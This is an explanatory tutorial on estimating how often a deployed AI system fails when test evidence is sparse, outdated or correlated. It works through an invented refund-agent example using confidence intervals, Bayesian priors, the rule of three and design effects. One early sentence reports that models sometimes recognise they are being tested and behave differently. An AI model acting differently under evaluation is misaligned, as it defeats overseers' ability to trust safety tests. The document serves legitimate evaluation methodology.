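# Estimating the risk of deployed AI systems from few, old or correlated test results

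## What is being estimated and why the evidence is thin

Risk estimation for AI systems means putting a number on how likely a system is to produce a particular bad outcome once people use it. Developers do it before they release a model, and companies do it before they offer a chatbot to customers. European Union law also calls for it. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) explain in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, but that no official guidance so far gives a method for calculating it. Many of the methods in use come from older fields, such as weather forecasting and reliability engineering, which studies how often machines break down.

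The evidence is usually poor. Test sets for language models contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives three further reasons why ordinary safety tests reveal little about how often a model will misbehave in use: the tests cover too few kinds of use, their writers choose prompts for difficulty, and models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. People still have to base decisions on these results, so it matters whether the probabilities estimated from them are calibrated, meaning that events given a 1% chance happen about 1% of the time.

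### An invented example

Suppose a company runs a customer-service agent, a language model that talks to customers, looks up their orders and issues refunds. The company worries that the agent will promise refunds its rules do not allow. Its testers wrote 60 scenarios (such as a lost parcel, a double charge, or a return that arrives a day late) and ran the agent through each one 5 times, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. In these 300 runs, the agent made a forbidden promise 3 times, all in the same scenario. The company has since updated the agent, so the results describe the previous version. The new version will handle 100,000 conversations a month.

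This design is normal. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) includes a check in which agents handled 100 complaint scenarios five times each, and *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports 20 runs on each of 507 business tasks.

Three of the 300 test runs failed, a rate of 1%. Naively applying that rate to 100,000 conversations a month gives an estimate of 1,000 forbidden promises a month. The steps that follow test this estimate.

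### The event, the unit, the population and the period

A "40% chance of rain" can describe different events. Gasiola and colleagues point out that it could mean that it rained at some point on 40% of similar days in the past. It could also mean that rain will fall for about 40% of the day, in which case some rain is almost certain, or that it will fall on 40% of the region. Risk estimates for AI systems can be ambiguous in the same way. The chance that a given interaction causes harm is usually low, but the chance that at least one interaction causes harm during the year can be very high.

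The first step is to define what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) counts every response that the grader does not label safe and coherent, so gibberish is a failure alongside harmful instructions. Someone concerned only with harmful instructions would have to count failures differently in the same transcripts. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) also treats a correct answer based on invalid reasoning as a failure, but counts it as a success when a system notices it is stuck and hands the case to a person. For the refund agent, someone has to decide whether a promise counts as a failure if the agent takes it back two messages later or the payment system blocks it. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, separates the failure from the harm that remains after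 such controls have acted. It also requires the evaluator to define the failure, the unit of use, the time span and the consequence before calculating anything.

An estimated rate can differ several-fold depending on whether it is measured per message, per conversation or per user. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users in a given week, but 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. For signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to the chatbot, the figures are 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. These rates describe users' behavior rather than failures by the model, but the same arithmetic applies to failures. If the refund agent fails in 1% of conversations, independently each time, a customer who contacts it 12 times a year has an 11% chance of receiving at least one forbidden promise that year.

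A count becomes a rate only when it is divided by a measure of exposure, such as distance or time. Pan and colleagues show this with 479 occasions when self-driving test cars from four companies dropped out of autonomous mode on Californian roads. Ranking the companies by total dropouts gives a different order from ranking them by dropouts per mile. For an AI agent, the equivalent of miles might be hours of work or calls to outside software, but developers rarely publish these figures.

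A risk estimate also depends on the population of uses, meaning the mix of things people do with the system. On a set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, OpenAI's automated graders found that its updated GPT-5 model behaved as intended 91% of the time. The other 9% is not a forecast of failures in ordinary use, because OpenAI chose examples that were likely to draw out bad responses. It warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Rates also vary within real traffic. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the Claude chatbot and found a severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality in fewer than one in a thousand. Severe problems of the kinds it studied were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, so the overall figure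 would be a poor estimate for a relationship coach built on the same model.

The refund agent's 1% depends heavily on this mix. One scenario produced a forbidden promise in 3 of 5 runs, or 60%, and the other 59 produced none. Averaging over the test set gives each scenario a weight of one sixtieth, and 60% of one sixtieth is 1%. But nobody has checked whether one sixtieth of real customers bring that kind of problem. If one customer in a thousand does, the same results imply a failure rate of 0.06%, or 60 forbidden promises a month. If one in ten does, they imply 6%, or 6,000 a month.

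*New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, makes a related distinction between a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a test and its accuracy on the larger set of similar questions. The margins of error are wider for the second, since the test could have included other questions from that set. The company needs the second kind of estimate because it wants to know about its customers, and the 60 scenarios matter to it only as a sample.

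The period a risk estimate covers matters because failures accumulate over time and both the system and its users change. An estimate for the first month after launch may not hold for the twelfth month.

All these choices leave room for abuse. Gasiola and colleagues call it "risk hacking" when a provider picks whichever reading of probability makes its system look safe, and they recommend asking for estimates under several readings. From here on, the event for the refund agent is a promise of a refund that the rules forbid, the unit is one conversation, the population is every conversation that customers start with the new version, and the period is one month.

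### A rate per use and the chance of any failure

Two quantities are easy to confuse. The failure rate, p, is the probability that one use goes wrong. The other quantity is the probability that at least one of n uses goes wrong. One use goes well with probability 1 − p, so n independent uses all go well with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a system's failure rate is one in a million and it is used a million times, the chance that every use goes well is about 37%, and the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. The average number of failures is exactly one, but some batches of a million uses contain two or three failures and others contain none, so the chance of at least one is lower than people often expect.

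| Uses, at a failure rate of one in a million | Average number of failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

Which quantity matters depends on the harm. At a 1% failure rate and 100,000 conversations a month, the refund company is almost certain to see at least one forbidden promise, so the more useful estimate is how many there will be. For a model that might explain how to make a chemical weapon, even one such answer may be too many, so the chance of any failure matters. Keeping that chance down to 1% over a million uses requires a failure rate of about one in a hundred million, which a test set of a few thousand queries cannot show directly.

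The formula assumes that every use has the same p, which is rarely true. Jones and colleagues let each query have its own probability of producing the bad behaviour. To get the probability that the behaviour occurs at least once, they multiply the probabilities that each query avoids it and subtract the product from 1. Much of the total risk often comes from a few queries that are unusually likely to produce the behaviour.

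Both versions also treat the uses as independent. Broadwater makes the same assumption and calls it a practical approximation, since faults in the servers or in the shared model can affect many responses at once. If failures cluster, the average number per month can stay the same while more months have none and the bad months have more.

### Sparse, stale, incomplete and correlated evidence

Evidence is sparse when there are too few observations to estimate the rate in question. If a model gives dangerous advice once in 100,000 conversations and its developer tests it on 1,000, there is a 99% chance that the developer will see no dangerous advice.

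Evidence is stale when it describes an earlier system or an earlier time. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) is a fairness audit of four language models that companies offer over the internet. Two have since been retired, a third is no longer available through the channel the auditors used, and the last is due for shutdown. The audit may have been sound, but a company that relies on it today is running a different model. Scores can differ widely between versions. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) cites scores of 33.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 74.9% for its successor GPT-5 on a software engineering test, although the test conditions also differed.

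Evidence is incomplete when it lacks something the estimate needs. An Air Canada chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The legal dispute documents that failure, but calculating a failure rate also requires the number of conversations in which the chatbot was right. Pan and colleagues use such incident reports to classify causes and decline to calculate rates from them. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which two hospitals use the same diagnostic model and both measure 94% accuracy. One introduced the model in a randomised trial and logs every time a doctor overrules it. The other has only the accuracy figure, so it cannot tell whether patients do better with the model than without it.

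Correlated observations partly repeat one another. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 succeeded in 46% of its runs. If every run had an independent 46% chance of success, the model would succeed in all 20 runs of a task about once in five million tasks. It did so on 44 of the 507 tasks, and it failed all 20 runs on another 77. After the first few runs of a task, further runs of the same task add little information.

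The refund company's evidence has all four defects. Outsiders often cannot tell how weak such evidence is. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of bias in hiring software and found that 75% of the results came with no estimate of how much they might vary.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, define calibration using rain forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if it rained on about 30% of the days they gave a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage they used. The equivalent for AI risk is to collect every case in which a developer estimated a 1% chance of some failure and count how often the failure happened.

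The accuracy of a risk estimate is separate from the accuracy of the model, which is the share of answers it gets right. A developer can be far off in estimating the remaining errors of a model that is right 99% of the time, and can accurately estimate the errors of a bad model.

Intervals with a stated 95% chance of containing the true failure rate are calibrated if about 95% of them do contain it. Narrow intervals can be miscalibrated too. Suppose the refund company ran its 60 scenarios 5,000 times each instead of 5. With 300,000 runs, it could estimate the failure rate on those scenarios to within a small fraction of a percentage point. But the runs would still cover only 60 scenarios and the old version of the agent, so the true rate among customers might lie well outside the interval.

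Calibration alone is a low bar. Foster and Hart imagine a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 50% every day, and another says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one. Both are calibrated, but only one of them helps anybody decide whether to take an umbrella. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if it rained, 0 if it did not), tells them apart. Over one wet day and one dry day:

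Always 50%: ((1 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.5)²) / 2 = 0.25

100%, then 0%: ((1 − 1)² + (0 − 0)²) / 2 = 0

Lower Brier scores are better. A third forecaster, who says 75% before wet days and 25% before dry ones, is not calibrated, since it rains every time the forecast is 75%. That forecaster scores 0.0625 and still beats the calibrated one who always says 50%, because the Brier score is the sum of two parts, one for miscalibration and one for failing to separate wet days from dry ones. A developer who gave every product the same average failure probability could likewise be calibrated without knowing which product to hold back.

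The score comes from the US Weather Bureau, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a measure that forecasters could not improve by writing down something other than what they believed. In Brier's example it rained on 3 days out of 10. A forecaster who cannot tell the days apart does best by saying 30% every time, which scores 0.21 on the scale in use today. (Brier added up the errors for rain and for no rain, which doubles the figure to 0.42.)

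When failures are rare, this scoring method barely separates good forecasts from bad ones. If an event has a 1% chance of happening on each occasion, a forecaster who always says 1% has an expected score of 0.0099, and one who always says 0% has an expected score of 0.01, where lower is better. There is a 37% chance that the event never happens in 100 occasions, in which case the forecaster who always said 0% gets the better score.

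## Estimating a failure rate from few tests, or from tests with no failures

The refund agent's estimated failure rate of 1% comes from 3 failures in 300 runs. A true rate of 0.5% or 2% could easily have produced the same count, so the estimate needs a range around it. The simplest methods for calculating that range assume that the runs are independent and share one failure rate. The refund tests don't meet those assumptions, since all three failures came from one scenario, so the ranges below are too narrow. They show how much uncertainty would remain even if the assumptions held.

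### Why the textbook interval fails

The textbook method relies on the central limit theorem, a result in statistics by which the average of many independent observations roughly follows a bell curve. With k failures in n runs, the observed rate is p̂ = k/n, and the 95% interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

For 3 failures in 300 runs, this gives −0.1% to 2.1%, although a failure rate can't be negative. With no failures, p̂ and the square root would both be 0. The interval would then shrink to a single point at 0%, even though 300 runs without a failure don't prove that the agent never fails.

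In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) calculated confidence intervals for language models' success rates on 15 problems from a mathematics competition. Some of the textbook intervals had zero width, and others extended outside the range from 0 to 100%. They also simulated tests with known success rates, drawing 100 rates at random and generating 200 tests for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). Even with 100 questions, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

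Bowyer and colleagues accept the textbook confidence interval for tests with thousands of questions. This is too lenient for rare failures, because the number of failures matters more than the number of runs. If a system fails on average once in 1,000 uses, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 test runs will show no failures, and the interval will then contain only zero. The "95%" interval therefore misses the true rate at least 37% of the time.

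### Exact and Bayesian intervals

The Clopper–Pearson interval does without the bell curve. It uses the exact probability of k failures in n independent runs at a failure rate p, which is

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k runs fail. The upper limit is the rate at which 3 or fewer failures in 300 runs would have only a 2.5% chance. The lower limit is the rate at which 3 or more would have only a 2.5% chance. For the refund agent the limits are 0.2% and 2.9%, or between 200 and 2,900 forbidden promises in a month of 100,000 conversations.

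This interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. It is often wider than necessary, so Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval. The Wilson interval adjusts the bell-curve method by calculating the spread from each candidate rate instead of from the observed rate. For the refund agent, it is 0.3% to 2.9%.

They also recommend Bayesian intervals. A Bayesian analysis describes the unknown rate with a probability distribution, called the prior before the test results come in and the posterior afterwards. For tests that either pass or fail, a convenient prior is the beta distribution. It has two parameters, a and b, which act roughly like a record of a earlier failures and b earlier successes. Beta(1, 1) is the uniform prior, under which every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After k failures in n runs,

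Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k),

and the average of the new distribution is (a + k)/(a + b + n).

With the uniform prior, the refund results give Beta(4, 298), which has an average of 4/302, or 1.3%. The 95% credible interval, the range that contains the rate with 95% probability given the prior and the data, is 0.4% to 2.9%, close to the exact interval. The prior still matters a good deal after three failures. A company that started with Beta(1, 999), which has an average of 0.1%, would end with an average of 4/1,300, or 0.3%.

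In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, credible intervals from a uniform prior came close to their stated coverage at every sample size. But in the main simulations they drew the true rates from a uniform distribution, exactly as the prior assumes. When they drew the rates differently, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the textbook ones, which is weaker support for using them.

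Failure rates of deployed systems are mostly near zero, where the uniform prior can give an interval that misses the true rate. If a system fails once in 100,000 uses, 300 test runs will almost certainly produce no failures, and the uniform prior then gives a 95% interval of about 0.008% to 1.2%. The whole interval is above the true rate of 0.001%, so in this case the error is on the cautious side. A one-sided bound, which gives only an upper limit on the rate, avoids the problem.

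### The rule of three

Suppose that all 300 runs had been clean and independent. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which the chance of n clean runs, (1 − p)^n, falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n,

since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. This is the rule of three. For 300 clean runs, the bound is about 1%. (The two-sided exact interval leaves only 2.5% above its upper limit, so that limit is about 3.7/n.)

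| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed for 95% confidence | Clean runs needed for 99% confidence | Chance that 300 runs are all clean at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 4.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 97% |
| 1 in a million | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 | 99.97% |

A single failure raises the first requirement from 299 runs to 473, and two failures raise it to 628.

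Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to tests that try to provoke harmful answers. AdvBench, a widely used set, has 520 prompts. If a model passes all of them, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or one in 174. A model with a true rate of one in 1,000 would have a 59% chance of passing every prompt. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence takes 2,995 prompts without a failure, and the largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined has 2,100.

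Testers often run each prompt only a few times, which gives little information about how often that prompt fails. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 81.7% of prompt-model pairs had no failures in three runs. Three runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above 63%, with 95% confidence. One model failed in about 32% of its runs overall, yet had no failures on roughly two-thirds of the prompts.

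Kaur also asks how much a test with no failures should change someone's mind. Suppose someone thinks a model's failure rate is equally likely to be one in 100 prompts or one in 200. After 520 prompts with no failures, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 7%. If the choice is instead between one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the same result lowers that probability only to 44%. A test set large enough for common harms can therefore be nearly useless for rare ones.

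The amount of evidence needed depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and that the two possible failure rates, one twice the other, again start out equally likely. Kaur calculates that justifying release then takes 915 prompts with no failures if the higher rate is one in 100, and 92,097 if it is one in 10,000.

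Rare failures can also make rules for stopping early end a test too soon. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software from the UK AI Security Institute that stops a test once the credible interval is narrow enough. In nine trials it would have cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97%, changing the scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the interval narrows quickly when the measured rate is near zero. With a uniform prior, 100 clean runs give a 97% interval about 4 percentage points wide. That would meet the 5-point limit used in those trials, even though the true rate could be 0% or 3%. The software therefore multiplies the width by five when the measured rate is below 1%. With the same prior, testing would then continue for about 420 clean runs, which still would not rule out rates of up to 0.7%. None of the nine trials had a rate low enough to trigger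 this safeguard, which Pilditch tested separately.

### The limits of testing alone

Engineers ran into this problem decades ago with software for aircraft and nuclear reactors. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. If the assessor has no other knowledge of it, their model gives a probability of

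t₀/(t₀ + t)

that it will run for another t hours without failing. For t = t₀ this is one half, so the program has even odds of lasting as long again as it already has. The usual requirement for critical systems on passenger aircraft was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even odds of running for a billion hours would take a billion hours of clean testing, about 114,000 years.

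Butler and Finelli at NASA reached the same conclusion in the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated that if a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testing one copy would take 1.1 million years on average to produce the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

They allowed one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs in use but can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 16 days. Language models are closer to this case than aircraft controls are, since developers can run thousands of test conversations in parallel. Running three million test conversations may be affordable, but finding that many realistic ones and checking the results is harder. A grader that wrongly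 flags one good conversation in 1,000 would raise 3,000 false alarms that someone would have to sort through.

In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) defends putting numbers on software failures. He shows that this is possible in at least one meaningful case, but agrees that it is unlikely to be practical in every case. This is consistent with the 1993 argument, which concerns extremely low failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini themselves thought ordinary testing could support modest claims.

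Testers can sometimes replace many weak tests with a few strong ones. Kaur gives the example of an attack that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the attack fails, that is as strong evidence that the model is safe as about 4,400 prompts without a failure would be that its failure rate is one in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000. But the tester has to know both percentages, and measuring the first requires a model that is known to be unsafe. Methods for rare events extrapolate to failures that nobody has observed, which requires further assumptions.

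Another answer is to design the rest of the system so that nobody has to rely on such a low failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which assessors could never assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. Any further safety had to come from separate mechanisms. The refund company could similarly have its payment system block forbidden refunds, which would limit the cost of a bad promise but not make such promises rarer.

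### How much the prior matters when nothing has failed

When no test has failed, the estimated failure rate depends heavily on the prior. In each row below, the agent has passed the same 300 independent runs.

| Prior | Average failure rate before testing | Average after 300 clean runs | Expected forbidden promises in 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 0.33% | 331 |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 0.17% | 166 |
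| Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 0.25% | 250 |
| Beta(0.01, 0.99) | 1% | 0.0033% | 3 |
| Beta(1, 9,999) | 0.01% | 0.0097% | 10 |

Statisticians commonly use both Beta(1, 1) and Beta(0.5, 0.5) as priors to represent ignorance, but after 300 runs with no failures, the average failure rates they give differ by a factor of two. Beta(1, 99) and Beta(0.01, 0.99) both start with an average of 1%, but after the same test their averages differ by a factor of 75. This is because Beta(0.01, 0.99) puts nearly all its probability very close to zero and a little on high rates, and the test nearly rules out the high rates. With Beta(1, 9,999), the test hardly changes the average.

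Littlewood and Strigini give an example of the same effect. Suppose an assessor wants even odds that a program will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only 1,000. In the simplest version of their model, the assessor must already believe before the test that the program has even odds of lasting 999,000 hours.

Littlewood and Strigini show that a developer's short record of success does little to justify a strong prior. If a development method has produced n systems, all successful, and the assessor starts from a uniform prior, the probability that the next system succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is 92%, which leaves a one-in-twelve chance that the next system misses its target. Results from related systems can also inform a prior if the systems are similar enough.

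### Conservative Bayesian inference

Few assessors can defend a complete prior distribution. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) calls choosing any particular family of distributions questionable when there is little or no failure data. But an assessor may be able to defend a single statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000". Conservative Bayesian inference starts from such statements and finds the most pessimistic conclusion that any prior consistent with them would allow.

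Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, first set out the method for independent runs, then extend it to correlated ones. The assessor chooses a bound b that the failure rate must not exceed and a stricter goal ε that the developers were aiming for. Before testing, the assessor also states a confidence θ that the rate is at or below ε. Many priors fit this statement, because it doesn't specify how the probability θ is spread between 0 and ε or how the remaining 1 − θ is spread above ε.

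Suppose that n runs are all clean. The worst prior is the one under which these runs do the least to support the claim that the rate is below b. Clean runs favour low rates, so this prior puts all of θ at the highest rate that still meets the goal, which is ε itself. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above b, because among the unacceptable rates that is where clean runs are least surprising. It leaves nothing between ε and b, since probability there would count in the system's favour. Bayes' theorem then gives the lowest possible confidence that the rate is below b:

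θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n].

In an example from Salako and Zhao, θ is 75%, ε is one in 100,000 and b is one in 10,000. After 10,000 clean runs:

Probability of the clean runs at rate ε: (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 0.905

Probability of the clean runs at rate b: (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 0.368

Lowest confidence: 0.75 × 0.905 / (0.75 × 0.905 + 0.25 × 0.368) ≈ 88%

The confidence has risen from 75% to at least 88%, and it reaches 95% after about 20,500 runs without a failure. A beta prior consistent with the same statement gives higher confidence, because it also includes beliefs that the assessor never stated.

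The worst prior depends on the question. The prior above is the worst for confidence in a bound, but a different one is the worst for the expected failure rate or for the chance of surviving the next 1,000 uses. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that using the worst prior for one question to answer another gives an overly optimistic answer.

If the assessor has not ruled out a failure rate of exactly zero, a single failure drops the lowest confidence to 0%. The worst prior can put all of θ at zero, and the failure rules that rate out, because a system with a zero failure rate cannot fail. To get a useful answer after a failure, the assessor has to state a further belief, for instance that the rate is almost certainly not below one in a million.

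Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, treat such cases more generally. An assessor divides the range from 0 to 1 into any number of intervals and gives each a probability. Salako and Muhammad then give an explicit solution for the lowest probability, over all priors that match the assessor's probabilities, that the next m uses all succeed after any number of past successes and failures. Earlier work had mostly solved special cases one at a time. The prior that gives this lowest probability puts each interval's probability at a single point, usually an end of the interval.

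For comparison, they consider an assessor with a uniform prior, who needs 4,602 clean runs to be 99% sure that the next 46 uses will succeed. A conservative assessor who assumes only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rate (below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000) needs 46,861. If one run fails, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320. As the ranges are divided more finely, the conservative answer approaches the uniform-prior answer, so the tenfold gap comes from the details of the uniform prior that the conservative assessor does not assume. With some divisions, no number of later successes is enough after one failure.

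The main objection to the method is that someone still has to choose θ. In the example from Salako and Zhao, changing θ changes the amount of testing enormously:

| Confidence θ before testing that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | Clean runs needed for 95% confidence that it is below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 25% | about 44,900 |
| 50% | about 32,700 |
| 75% | about 20,500 |
| 90% | about 8,300 |
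| 95% | none |

For comparison, the rule of three requires 29,956 runs. An assessor who is confident enough at the start can skip testing. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that these partial beliefs strongly influence the result, and that the best way to obtain them from experts is still an open question.

Defenders of the method reply that an ordinary Bayesian analysis depends on θ too, because any complete prior implies a value for it. A complete prior also implies beliefs about infinitely many other ranges, which Salako and Zhao think an assessor often cannot realistically specify. The conservative method needs only one or two numbers, which a regulator can question directly. This is a good reason to prefer it to a complete prior that nobody can justify, but it doesn't show that the chosen θ is right.

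The result is also a lower limit rather than a calibrated probability. If assessors' starting confidence is accurate and the runs are independent, at least 95% of the systems that the method gives 95% will meet the bound. If assessors are overconfident, this guarantee no longer holds. For example, if they are 75% confident that systems meet the developers' goal but only half of those systems do, the method would still report 95% after 20,500 runs without a failure, while the share of systems that meet the bound could be as low as 86%.

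## Repeated runs, related questions and graders that share mistakes

The refund agent's 300 test runs provide less evidence than 300 separate conversations would, because all three forbidden promises came from one scenario. Graders that share mistakes and related questions cause the same problem.

### The design effect

Suppose testers run each scenario m times, for n runs in all, and any two runs of the same scenario have a correlation of ρ. If ρ is 0, one run gives no information about the next. If ρ is 1, all runs of a scenario end the same way. Let σ² be the variance of a single run. The variance of the total is then nσ², plus ρσ² for every ordered pair of different runs that share a scenario. There are n(m − 1) such pairs, so dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

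(σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The first part is the variance that n independent runs would have. The part in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which correlation inflates that variance. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent runs that would provide as much information.

The usual estimate of ρ is the intraclass correlation, which *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) applies to repeated runs of AI agents. It is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between scenarios. In the refund tests, one scenario failed in 60% of its runs, the other 59 never failed, and the overall average was 1%:

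Variance between runs of the same scenario: 5 × 0.6 × 0.4 / (60 × 4) = 0.005

Variance of the scenarios' averages: (0.59² + 59 × 0.01²) / 59 = 0.006

Part of that due to run-to-run noise: 0.005 / 5 = 0.001

Variance between scenarios: 0.006 − 0.001 = 0.005

Correlation ρ: 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.005) = 0.5

Design effect: 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3

Effective sample size: 300 / 3 = 100

The 3 failures in 300 runs therefore give about as much information as 1 failure in 100 independent runs. The exact interval for 1 in 100 is about 0.03% to 5.5%, or roughly 25 to 5,450 forbidden promises a month. Counting scenarios instead of runs gives almost the same interval. One scenario in 60 produced failures, and the exact interval for 1 in 60 is 0.04% to 8.9%. Multiplying by that scenario's 60% failure rate gives 0.03% to 5.4%.

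The estimate of ρ is unreliable because it depends on a single scenario. If two of the failures had come from one scenario and the third from another, the estimate would have been 0.16 and the effective sample size 182. If all three had come from different scenarios, the estimate would have been about zero. If no run had failed, the data would have contained no information about ρ. The cautious choice in that case is to set ρ to 1 and count only the 60 scenarios, which raises the rule-of-three upper bound from 1% to 5%.

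The design effect also helps in planning a test. With ρ at 0.5:

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Total runs | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5 | 300 | 3 | 100 |
| 60 | 20 | 1,200 | 10.5 | 114 |
| 60 | 1,000 | 60,000 | 500.5 | 120 |
| 120 | 5 | 600 | 3 | 200 |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 1 | 300 |

With 60 scenarios, the effective sample size cannot exceed 60/0.5, or 120, however many times each is run. Writing 300 scenarios and running each once would have given the company three times as much information from the same number of runs.

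### Clustered standard errors

Test questions can be related without being repeated. Reading tests often have several questions about one passage, and multilingual tests include the same problem in many languages. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) brought a method for such data, clustered standard errors, from the social sciences to language model testing. The method doesn't require a separate estimate of ρ. The analyst takes each result's deviation from the overall average and adds up the deviations within each group, or cluster. The analyst then squares these totals, sums the squares, takes the square root and divides by n to get the standard error. Deviations within a cluster mostly cancel if the results are unrelated, but they accumulate if the results tend to go the same way, which makes the standard error larger.

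Miller applied this to three tests, using models from the AI company Anthropic. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, and 1.10 on the reading test RACE-H. Squaring the ratio gives the design effect, which is about 9.3 for DROP, so its 9,622 questions gave as much information as about 1,000 independent ones.

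For the refund agent, the deviations add up to 2.95 in the failing scenario and −0.05 in each of the other 59. The clustered standard error is √(2.95² + 59 × 0.05²)/300, or 0.99 percentage points, compared with 0.57 from the ordinary formula. But the usual 95% interval is then −0.9% to 2.9%, which includes impossible negative failure rates, because the method still relies on the bell curve and only one scenario contains a failure.

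Resampling doesn't solve this. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes software that repeatedly resamples whole clusters at random, with replacement, and records how much the average varies. About 36% of these resamples of the refund tests would leave out the failing scenario, and the interval would run from 0% to 3%. No resample can contain a kind of failure that the 60 scenarios missed. When only one or two clusters contain failures, an exact interval based on the effective sample size is safer.

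### More runs cannot replace more tasks

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of uncertainty for agents. Suppose an agent attempts M tasks N times each, and each task has its own success probability. Let τ² be the variance of those probabilities across tasks, and q the average variance of a single attempt at a given task. The variance of the overall success rate is

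τ²/M + q/(NM).

More attempts shrink only the second term. The first depends on the number of tasks.

Their example simulates 20 tasks with 20 attempts each. The success rate was 48%, with a standard error of 7.3 percentage points. Treating all 400 attempts as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 points, about a third of the correct figure. Unlimited attempts at the same 20 tasks would have lowered the standard error only to about 7.1 points, because run-to-run noise contributed so little to it.

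This matters whenever the tasks represent a wider population, as the refund scenarios do. The formula assumes that the tasks are a random sample from that population, but the refund company's testers chose their scenarios by hand. Milletarì and Kundu note that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

The same reasoning applies to related scenarios. If ten of the refund scenarios are variations on a lost parcel, they may all fail for the same reason, and the analyst should treat them as one cluster. The choice of groups can also inflate ρ. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), which measures how consistently different agent configurations perform, warns against pooling scores from several tasks with different averages, because differences between the tasks would then count as differences between configurations.

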